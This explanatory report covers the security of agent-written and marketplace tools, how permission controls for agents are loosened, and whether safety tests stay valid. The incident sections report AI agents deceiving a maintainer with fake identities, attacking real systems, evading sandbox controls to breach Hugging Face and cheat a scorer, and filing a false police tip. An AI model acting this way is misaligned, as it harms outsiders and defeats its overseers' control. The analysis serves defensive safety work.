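A tool that passed every test can still fail when its inputs change. One of Amazon's data sources switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. A tool that compares this value with a threshold of 50 would then give the wrong verdict without crashing. Another agent, which reviews the tools' logs, noticed the change. In another case, a field had one data type in testing and another in production. Code that the agent wrote afresh had handled the difference without reporting it, while the fixed tool stopped with an error that helped the engineers find the inconsistency.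 When a tool stops with an error, the agent goes back to writing code for that check.

The biologist would face the same problem if she bought a microscope that records brightness from 0 to 65,535 instead of 0 to 255. A tool with a fixed threshold of 120 would turn almost the whole image white. She should count a few images by hand whenever the microscope, the dye or the type of cell changes. If any of these changes every week, or if she has only ten images to count, the agent should write new code each time and not save it to the library.

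## Are tools that agents write or adopt safe to run?

A tool can return the right answer every time and still be unsafe. Suppose another lab sends the biologist its images in an archive, a single file that holds many others, and her agent writes a tool called `unpack` to extract them into a folder. An archive stores a path for each file, and a hostile sender can include a path that leads outside that folder. If `unpack` follows such paths without checking them, it can overwrite files elsewhere on her computer.

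`unpack` has an accidental vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. The agent could also download a tool in which somebody has deliberately hidden harmful code. Tests with ordinary inputs may miss both problems, because triggering the flaw takes a malicious archive and the hidden code may stay inactive until it receives a particular input.

### Flaws in the agent's own tools

Besides the self-training experiments described earlier, Shao and colleagues tested agents that write and reuse tools. They made 25 pairs of tasks, each based on a different known type of vulnerability. The first task was harmless, such as extracting an archive, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar, but a flaw could now do damage because, for example, the archive might contain a hostile path. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the record of the second task and judged whether the agent had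 worked safely. If not, it decided whether the tool itself was flawed or the agent had used a sound tool carelessly. These are the percentages of unsafe runs:

| Model | All unsafe runs | Flawed tool | Sound tool, careless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 48 | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68 | 48 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 | 28 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 28 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 32 | 36 |
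| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 32 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 24 | 32 |
| Average | 65.5 | 34.5 | 31.0 |

The introduction to the paper puts the rate at over 76%, but 76% is the result for the worst model.

In one case, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless request and later used it to decide which web addresses to trust. The tool looked only at how an address ended, so it accepted `malicious_example.com` as part of the trusted site `example.com`.

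Careless use is harder to spot because the code may have no flaw. In one case, GPT-4.1 wrote a tool that removed columns such as names and phone numbers from a customer database. It then reused the tool on medical records, which also listed each patient's age, gender, postal code, department and medication. The tool left those columns in, although someone could combine them to identify a patient.

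In another case, the agent had a tool that made two folders identical. When a user asked it to update one settings file on a live system, it chose that tool, which would have deleted every other settings file in the folder. These two cases come from a separate set of five that the researchers wrote to show more realistic risks, so they don't count towards the 65.5%. In the medical case, the user also encouraged the agent to reuse the tool by mentioning a tight deadline and asking it to use existing data-processing capabilities.

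With 25 cases, a rate of 68% in the table has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The best and worst models differ by only five cases, which is too few to rank the models. The researchers also chose every case to expose a known weakness, so the rate would probably be lower in everyday tool making.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the runs, including its own, and rated its own safest, though by only one case. Human experts checked all 25 verdicts for each of GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, and their agreement with the judge was good. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Qwen3-235B. Nobody reported the same check for Gemini's runs. The judge was also given examples of vulnerable code for each case, which may have helped it find real flaws or led it to report flaws that weren't there.

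The biggest gap is that Shao and colleagues don't report any runs in which the agent did the second task without its stored tool. A model that writes an unsafe `unpack` for the first task might write equally unsafe code for the second, in which case reuse would add nothing to the rate. An experimenter could test this by emptying the tool library between the two tasks. The agent's instructions also included a promised reward for helpful tools and didn't mention security, so the results don't show how well these models write secure tools when asked to.

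The 65.5% figure is therefore evidence that agents often work insecurely when nobody tells them to be careful, but it doesn't measure the effect of reusing tools. Reuse does make a flaw last longer. An attacker who finds the flaw in `unpack` can exploit it every time the agent opens an archive, until somebody repairs the tool.

Published tools have similar flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in software for MCP. Most involved command injection (the software runs part of its input as a command), path traversal (the flaw in `unpack`) or remote code execution (an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine). *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools. Both studies started from already reported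 flaws, so they can't show whether agents make these mistakes more often than people do.

### Malicious code in repositories

To test the second danger, Shao and colleagues had a model create 371 altered versions of eight popular GitHub projects, including the protein-structure program AlphaFold, with harmful code hidden in each version. They converted each version into a single long text and asked six models to package it as a tool. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each refused one version (0.27%), and Qwen3-235B refused the most, 27 (7.28%).

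These rates are very low, but the instructions discouraged close inspection. They told the model to "mainly read the readme", the project's introductory document, and to treat the code as a reference. They also required an answer in a fixed format and didn't mention refusing. An agent that has to install and run a repository, as ToolMaker does, would see more of the code, but it might run the harmful part before noticing it.

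When the researchers told the models to assess the project's safety and refuse to package it if it was unsafe, the refusal rate rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So these models could recognise much of the harmful code when told to check for it, but each still failed to refuse about 115 of the 371 altered projects. Qwen2.5-72B improved noticeably less, which the researchers attribute to its weaker understanding of code.

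The rise may also partly reflect the scoring. Under the published instructions, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the model noticed any security problem or built any security measure into the tool, rather than whether it refused. A model that packaged the harmful project but added a check on the tool's inputs could therefore be counted as refusing, and a prompt about safety makes such additions more likely.

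Shao and colleagues report no test of the same prompt on harmless repositories, although the check's usefulness depends on the result. If a model also refused 69% of harmless repositories, its refusals would not help the biologist distinguish them from malicious ones. If it instead refused 10% of harmless repositories, and 10 of every 1,000 repositories were malicious, it would refuse about 7 malicious ones and 99 harmless ones, so roughly 14 of every 15 refusals would be false alarms. The share of malicious repositories among those it accepted would still fall from 1% to about 0.35%. The check might therefore be worthwhile for the biologist, who can look for another program, but an operator who needs one particular repository would have to review the refusal.

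People may not be much better at this. According to *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), user studies found that people commonly had difficulty identifying malicious MCP servers.

### How much is malicious?

Agents can also get tools from public collections. Many offer skills, which are packages with a `SKILL.md` file of written instructions and sometimes scripts. One such collection is ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026).

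The article reports that an audit by the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub (12%). *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a much larger academic study, started from 98,380 skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 (0.16%) were malicious. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

Most of this gap comes from a single campaign, which was responsible for 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found. It used them to get users to install a data-stealing program presented as a prerequisite. Without those 335, Koi's count would be 6 in 2,522, or 0.24%. One group was also behind 54.1% of the malicious activity in the academic study. The share of malicious skills can therefore jump when one attacker uploads hundreds of copies, and it is weak evidence of how many people install them.

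Both counts may be too low. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand, but the researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged.

The marketplaces' own scanners flag far more skills. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that they flag 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The confirmed cases suggest that most of these flags are false alarms or concern something less serious than malware.

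### How much is vulnerable?

Flaws are much more common than malicious code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. According to the summary in *SkillProbe* (2026), 26.1% of them had at least one vulnerability, and skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. The collection did not include malicious skills that the marketplaces had already removed.

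But an attacker may not be able to exploit a vulnerability that a scanner reports. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) looked for scripts that pass an agent's input to something that runs commands or code. The scanner flagged 848 skills, and the researchers confirmed that 315 (37.1%) were exploitable. In 81 of the flagged skills, the written instructions told the agent to pass material from users or outside sources to the vulnerable script, so an agent that follows them correctly can expose the script to an attacker.

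Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, made a similar correction for MCP. He scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public registry, and the scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 11.14%. After he checked 414 findings by hand and corrected for false alarms, the estimate fell to about 7.6%. The most common problem was servers accepting network connections without authentication.

Kraishan also found that a server's behaviour can change after someone has checked it. Of the servers with more than one version, 51.1% changed what they offered between versions, and 40.6% did so silently. Another 4.2% kept their name in the registry but sent users to a different host, and MCP doesn't notify people who have already installed the server. Many of these changes were probably ordinary updates, but attackers can also make changes this way. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills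 are hitting more victims than ever* describes a case, reported by the security company Zenity Labs, in which attackers copied existing skills and added malicious code later.

### What scanners miss

Scanning is the most common remedy. After the attacks on ClawHub, OpenClaw had the malware-scanning service VirusTotal check every published skill and rescan all active skills daily. The marketplace blocks skills the scan identifies as malicious and puts a warning on suspicious ones. But many of the infected skills looked clean and told the agent to download the harmful program from somewhere else, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*.

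*MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that an attacker can put malicious content in a skill's description or written instructions as well as in its scripts. A scanner that reads only code can't catch malicious text in the description or instructions. Scanners may also look better in tests than they are, because *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found that tests on artificial attacks understate how hard real malicious skills are to detect.

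Security companies have published some striking failures, but they often sell competing protection, so their reports need careful reading. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company AIR got its own test skill past scanners from Cisco and Nvidia, and that the skill reached 26,000 agents by AIR's count. The skill was harmless, so the scanners were not clearly wrong to approve it. The test is better evidence of how far an unknown publisher's skill can spread than of scanner failure.

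Tools that an agent writes itself also need scanning, and a scanner helps only if every new tool passes through it. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent that updates its own tools and memory. Its built-in scanner blocked one. They also report that all 40 attacks persisted in the system, which is hard to reconcile with one being blocked, but by either figure the scanner gave almost no protection against these attacks.

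The two dangers can also combine. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes how an agent can read a harmful pattern in someone else's code and reproduce it in a tool it writes. Operators therefore shouldn't exempt a tool from scanning just because the agent wrote it.

Running a tool can reveal problems that are missed when reading its code. *TRUSS* (2026) describes a system that runs each skill it generates, checks for safety violations and uses any it finds to revise the skill before storing it. Such a test could expose the problem in `unpack` if one of the trial archives contained a hostile path. It would be less likely to catch code that causes harm only on a particular date or with a particular input.

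### Review on reuse

No scan would have prevented the mistake with the medical records, because the privacy tool's code worked as intended. Shao and colleagues suggest that a second model should check each reuse in its new setting, but they didn't test the idea. Such a check makes sense because, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, success on one task shows that a tool is useful but doesn't authorize the agent to use it more widely.

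The reviewing model would need a record of what each tool was for, so the library could store a short note listing the data the tool was written for and everything it deletes, overwrites or sends. A note such as "removes names and phone numbers from customer records" would give the reviewer a clear reason to block the tool's use on patients' ages and postal codes. The review would add a model call to each reuse, so an operator might limit reviews to tools that handle private data or make changes that are hard to undo.

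The library also needs a record of changes. Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log and a way to restore earlier versions. Deleting one bad tool may not be enough, because the agent may have copied its code into others. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well existing methods repair these copies.

### Signatures and fixed versions

A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file or those around it are safe. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) relays an example from AIR in which malicious skills included a genuine, signed program that loaded the attacker's unsigned file from the same folder. One of these skills was still listed on Skills.sh with three passed security audits. This is a second-hand account from a vendor, but the weakness it describes doesn't depend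 on the exact numbers.

Operators can add to the protection a signature gives by fixing the tool's version. When they review a tool, they record its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its files, and the harness blocks any version with a different hash. This keeps malicious code added in a later update from running, but it also delays security fixes until somebody reviews them. It doesn't help with a tool that runs on someone else's server, because the owner can change the program without changing the files on the user's computer.

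### Narrow rights for each tool

All the remedies so far depend on somebody recognising a bad tool or a bad use of a good one. Narrow permissions limit the damage when nobody does. According to *TRUSS*, a skill normally gets all the permissions its agent has. Most tools need far less. For example, `count_cells` only needs to read one folder of images and write to one folder of outlines, with no network access.

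With only those rights, a malicious `count_cells` could still return false counts or ruin the outlines, but it couldn't send the biologist's unpublished images to anyone. The limits work only if the tool runs as a separate program with its own permissions, because a Python function inside the agent's main session can do anything the session can. An operator also has to consider what tools can do together, since one may read private files and another may send messages.

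Narrow rights are the best place for the biologist to start, because they protect her against both dangers without requiring her to judge any code. If `unpack` can write only to the folder for incoming images, a hostile archive can damage files there but can't overwrite files elsewhere, even if nobody finds the flaw.

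## What happens when an agent's permissions are loosened?

Narrow rights limit the damage one bad tool can do, but somebody also has to decide how much the agent as a whole may do. Suppose the biologist asks another agent to book her a place in a gym class. It needs access to the gym's website and her login. If she also gives it her email, her bank card and permission to act without asking, it can deal with a full class or a late fee by itself, but it can also spend money or send messages against her wishes.

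### What an operator can loosen

| Constraint | What it helps prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Actions the user doesn't want, if she reads the request | Her time and attention, while the agent waits |
| Limits on file access | Reading, changing or deleting unrelated files | The agent can't use a file it needs outside the permitted folder |
| Limits on network access | Leaks of private data, and actions on other people's systems | The agent can't search, download or book anything beyond the approved sites |
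| Limits on credentials (passwords and access keys) | Actions in the user's name on accounts that have nothing to do with the task | Somebody has to set up access to each new account |
| Spending limit | Large purchases or computing bills | Legitimate purchases above the limit fail or need approval |
| Limit on running time | Endless loops, and long searches for a way round an obstacle | Long tasks stop unfinished |
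| Output filters | Text or actions that a classifier judges harmful, such as an attack on a website | The filter also stops some legitimate work, such as security testing |

These constraints depend on one another. A spending limit gives little protection if the agent has a password that lets it raise the limit. Permission to run any code may include several of the other permissions, since a program can do many things.

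The software's rules may also differ from what the user meant to allow. The biologist may give the agent her card on purpose, to pay for the class, but also give it access to her messages by mistake, because her browser is still logged in to her email. If the agent then tries to get a refund by emailing the gym that she is ill, it has acted beyond its permission, even though no software stopped it. An agent also acts beyond its permission if it gets past a control meant to stop it.

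### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this default is safe but prevents the user from starting a large task and walking away.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may read plans more carefully, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

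Many users remove permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Of the people who use Claude Code from the command line, 43% have a rule that allows any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. Experience seems to make people more permissive. The Decoder reported from an earlier Anthropic study that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the figure at over 40% by the 750th session.

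Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous requests by having 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

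Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on real projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells auto mode. Even so, a developer would have to block several times as many of these commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

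Data from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

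In the March tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had authorised. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences.

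Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. For routine work, this is probably better than permission prompts that nobody reads, and it lets people save their attention for a few decisions that matter.

### Least privilege for a gym booking

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the rights its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. For the gym booking, the biologist might choose these settings:

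| Constraint | Setting |
|---|---|
| Human approval | Ask before paying, and before changing or cancelling any booking |
| File access | None, apart from seeing when her calendar is free on Tuesday |
| Network access | The gym's booking site and its payment page |
| Credentials | Her gym login, which the harness removes after the booking |
| Spending | One payment of up to £12 |
| Running time | Ten minutes, after which the agent stops and reports |
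| Output filters | On |

If the class is full, the agent can tell her and ask about Wednesday. It can't email the instructor with an invented excuse or buy a £90 monthly pass. But if the gym has moved its payment page to another site, the booking fails until she approves the new address.

The approval rule is the hardest to enforce. Her gym login may allow the agent to cancel her membership, and the harness may detect only a click on a web page. Either a classifier has to identify what the click does, or the gym has to offer a more limited login. Even with perfect enforcement, the agent could choose the wrong class, because least privilege limits what it can access but doesn't improve its judgement.

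Agents don't reliably choose narrow permissions for themselves. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, but auto mode blocked the action.

Writing such a list for every task is tedious, so a general scheme has to be simpler. In auto mode, Claude can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review and undo those changes. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. This is a sensible compromise for other agents too, provided somebody can undo the unchecked actions.

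### The UK test: internet access on purpose

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately loosened two constraints in an evaluation. Agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. They had access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs (8%):

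| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to send harmful files to real people. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

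One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. The ten runs were therefore not independent, and 8% is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had not meant to authorise them to use that access on strangers, but nobody had told them not to. The software developer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given an open network and no classifiers. His criticism of the set-up is fair, but open access explains only how the agent could reach a maintainer. It doesn't explain why the agent invented people to deceive one.

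The test can't show how much either change contributed, because AISI doesn't report matched runs, in which the same models attempt the same tasks with only one thing changed. Separating the two effects would take four sets of runs:

| | Classifiers on | Classifiers off |
|---|---|---|
| Internet on | Not reported | 19 actions in 122 runs |
| Internet off | Not reported | Not reported |

Without internet access, none of the 19 actions could have reached anybody, however inclined the agent was to overstep. To learn whether access also increases that inclination, an evaluator would have to count attempts as well as successes, perhaps on a simulated internet, and use the same prompts with and without access. The prompts matter because a faulty one led the agent, in some runs, to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions,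 so the faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned and published, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks, ten times each, that hid instructions in material an agent reads. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked the agent's actions. The model and the attacks were the same, so the permission mode very likely caused the difference. For Anthropic's latest models, the success rate was 0.09% without checks and zero in auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the checks to prevent. These figures measure how easily an outsider can hijack an agent, not how often an agent oversteps by itself.

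AISI is building finer network controls into its simulated networks, and evaluators will have to justify internet access each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, since the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and nobody noticed until the 28th. Staff will check that each task has a solution within the rules.

### Anthropic's tests: internet access by mistake

In Anthropic's security tests, the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet connection. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, the agents had internet access without Anthropic's knowledge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations.

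The task in each case was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt set no limits on where to look. Three models responded differently when they came across real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In four runs, it obtained passwords or other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real in all four, but it didn't stop.
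- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public collection, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model's reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was simulated.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

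Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to do what people intend. That is reasonable for the early part of each run, because the prompt was false and such tests normally have realistic targets. It is much less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after identifying the system as real. Mythos 5 also went to great lengths to publish its package, which Anthropic itself says fell short of ideal behaviour.

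Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic says this may be a sign of progress, but warns that the three incidents weren't a controlled comparison. AISI's results are another reason for caution, because Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions there despite being newer than Opus 4.7.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and it contacted the organisations. It is expanding its monitoring and is checking outside companies' test environments more strictly. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an eight-week investigation. Under the agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it.

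### OpenAI's tests: past the controls

OpenAI's agents had much narrower network permissions while attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran with reduced safeguards but were not allowed to use the open internet or communicate with one another. They could install software through an internal package service.

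The agents got past these controls in July 2026. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and limited private data, and copied four private repositories. They also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

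Most of the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks they couldn't solve, and they hoped that data at Hugging Face would show how the automatic scorer worked. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents most responsible had also used an unusually large amount of reasoning, so a tighter limit on effort or running time might have helped.

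Some of the trouble started with a permission OpenAI granted on purpose, a shared credential for the package service. In May, the agents used it to leave notes for one another. OpenAI acknowledges that this required no software flaw. Installing packages should normally need only read access, so the credential was probably broader than necessary. But narrower rights would not have been enough. OpenAI removed the credential from new runs in early July, and within days the agents had found another way to leave messages.

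The agents also accepted permission from one another. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A few agents refused to take part. An agent can't grant permission it doesn't have, so a harness should accept approval only from the user or operator.

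OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation with the same problem, but they decided the run didn't need to stop. After an outage, OpenAI repaired the package service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began that week.

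OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that ChatGPT's system prompt and harness can reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, and "can" leaves the size of the usual reduction unclear. The ChatGPT comparison also changed the prompt and harness together, so it doesn't separate their effects, which is a smaller version of the problem in AISI's test.

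OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI is also isolating its sandboxes more strictly and rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. It paused some training and says the pause significantly hurt its research.

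Wijk and colleagues' account is a useful check because they took no payment and read transcripts that OpenAI hadn't edited. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, and they didn't examine the company's response or verify its own report.

### Forms that nobody asked for

Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases on 9 October 2026. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that Claude submitted forms it shouldn't have, used basic software flaws to run commands on other organisations' systems, and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that most cases happened in evaluations, but some came from Anthropic's internal use.

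In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved killing, falsely claiming to remember someone who matched a description. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* adds that the model had instructions to carry out tasks online and no instructions against submitting forms. The tip went to spam, and no investigator reviewed it.

Of these cases, this one is the most like the gym booking. Haiku was meant to have web access, and many online tasks involve filling in a form. A practical rule would let an agent fill in any form but require approval before it submits one that makes a claim in a person's name, costs money or goes to a public authority. A ban on all forms would be less practical because it would stop the gym agent from booking anything.

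Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The White House said the same day that AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with such incidents.

### When wider permissions are worth the risk

Tight permissions have drawbacks too. ToolMaker couldn't have installed any repositories without downloading packages, and if the gym agent asks the biologist six questions about one class, she might as well book it herself. If a strict rule interrupts people too often, they may also switch it off, which is less safe than keeping a somewhat looser one. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to turn off permission checks completely.

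Safety testing is another reason to loosen permissions. If AISI had left the classifiers on, it would have measured the model and its filters together, and might have learned little about what the model could do if somebody got round the filters. The permissive test also exposed sustained deception that AISI had never seen so clearly in the real world.

But the people who bore the risk hadn't agreed to take part. An open-source maintainer had to fend off people who didn't exist, and other people's computers ran Mythos 5's package. An evaluator can avoid much of this by giving the agent a closed copy of the internet with simulated users, though this is less realistic and the model may recognise that it's a copy. As Anthropic now argues, running a test without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained, so an evaluator who turns off the filters should also restrict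 the agent's network access more tightly.

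## Does a safety test still hold after an agent gains new actions?

A safety test of an agent covers one model with one set of tools and one set of permissions. Suppose the biologist's cell-counting agent passes the test in March. By June, her lab has fine-tuned the model, the agent has written twelve more tools, and she has given the agent access to her email. The March result may no longer apply.

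A safety test estimates how often an agent fails with a particular set of model weights, available actions and permissions. Fine-tuning changes the weights, a new tool changes the available actions and a looser rule changes the permissions. Any of these can change the failure rate. For example, fine-tuning on harmless web recordings made a Llama agent refuse harmful tasks less often.

Some results last longer than others. If the sandbox has no network connection, the agent can't email a file to anyone, whatever tools it writes, until somebody changes the permission. Similarly, a tool that the agent writes in its existing shell doesn't add to R(A), the set of outcomes it can reach. But most safety tests measure how often an agent does something, and adding or removing a tool can change that. For example, if the biologist deletes a well-tested `unpack`, the agent may write a worse one.

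The same mistake can also do more damage once an agent can take more actions. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of robots around this idea. A museum guide that misunderstands a visitor gives a bad answer, but a robot with arms making the same mistake could injure someone.

### Two harmless tools and one leak

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent that can open a biologist's unpublished results with `read_file` but can't send anything, and confirms that the tool opens only the permitted folder. The evaluator then tests an agent that can email the biologist's colleagues with `send_message` but has no access to private data, and confirms that the tool sends the right text to the right address. An agent with both tools could still follow a hidden instruction in a stranger's email to forward the results. Neither test could have found this leak, because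 neither agent could both read the results and send them.

The order matters because reading and then sending leaks the file, while the reverse order usually doesn't. An agent with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tools. Growing its library by half, from 20 tools to 30, therefore more than doubles the number of pairs, from 380 to 870.

If an evaluator sees no leak in 300 independent runs, she can be about 95% confident that the true leak rate is below 1%. At 300 runs per pair, testing every ordered pair of tools would take 114,000 runs for 20 tools and 261,000 for 30.

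Most pairs are harmless and don't need testing, such as checking a calendar and then running `count_cells`. If four of the 20 tools read private data and three others can send data out, only 12 pairs can leak data this way, and testing them takes 3,600 runs.

This shortcut depends on correct labels. A tool that opens web pages may seem to only read data, but it can also send data out in a web address. A short list of pairs also misses longer chains, such as one where the agent copies private results into a public folder and another tool uploads that folder a week later.

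It is safer for the harness to track private data while the agent works. Once the agent has read a private file, the harness can require approval for any action that sends data out, whichever tools were involved. The harness also needs to label copies of the file as private, or data can still leak through the public folder.

### The capability ratchet

Lin and colleagues argue that an agent's tool library becomes more dangerous over time. They list four things a self-evolving agent does with tools (create, select, refine and reuse them), and deleting is not one of them. They conclude that once a dangerous tool is in the library and has proved useful, it stays there in every later version of the agent. They call this the capability ratchet, after a mechanism that turns only one way.

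Selecting an agent for performance can also remove its protections. Lin and colleagues point out that if an agent can redesign itself, its guardrails and permission checks become parts it can optimise. Suppose a tool, `check_archive`, looks for hostile paths before `unpack` runs. If none of the practice archives is hostile, the check only slows the agent down, and a version without it scores better. The agent could lose the protection without anyone attacking it or intending harm.

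Their case studies compare OpenClaw, which has self-modification as an add-on, with Hermes, which is built around it. They divide possible points of attack into 25 categories and report that Hermes exposes 3.5 times as many as OpenClaw. The attacks that persisted in Hermes are good evidence that harmful material can stay in an agent after the attacker has left, but someone planted those attacks, and they were in only one system. The ratchet is a claim about what many rounds of selection do to useful tools, so testing it would require a long run that records every tool gained and lost.

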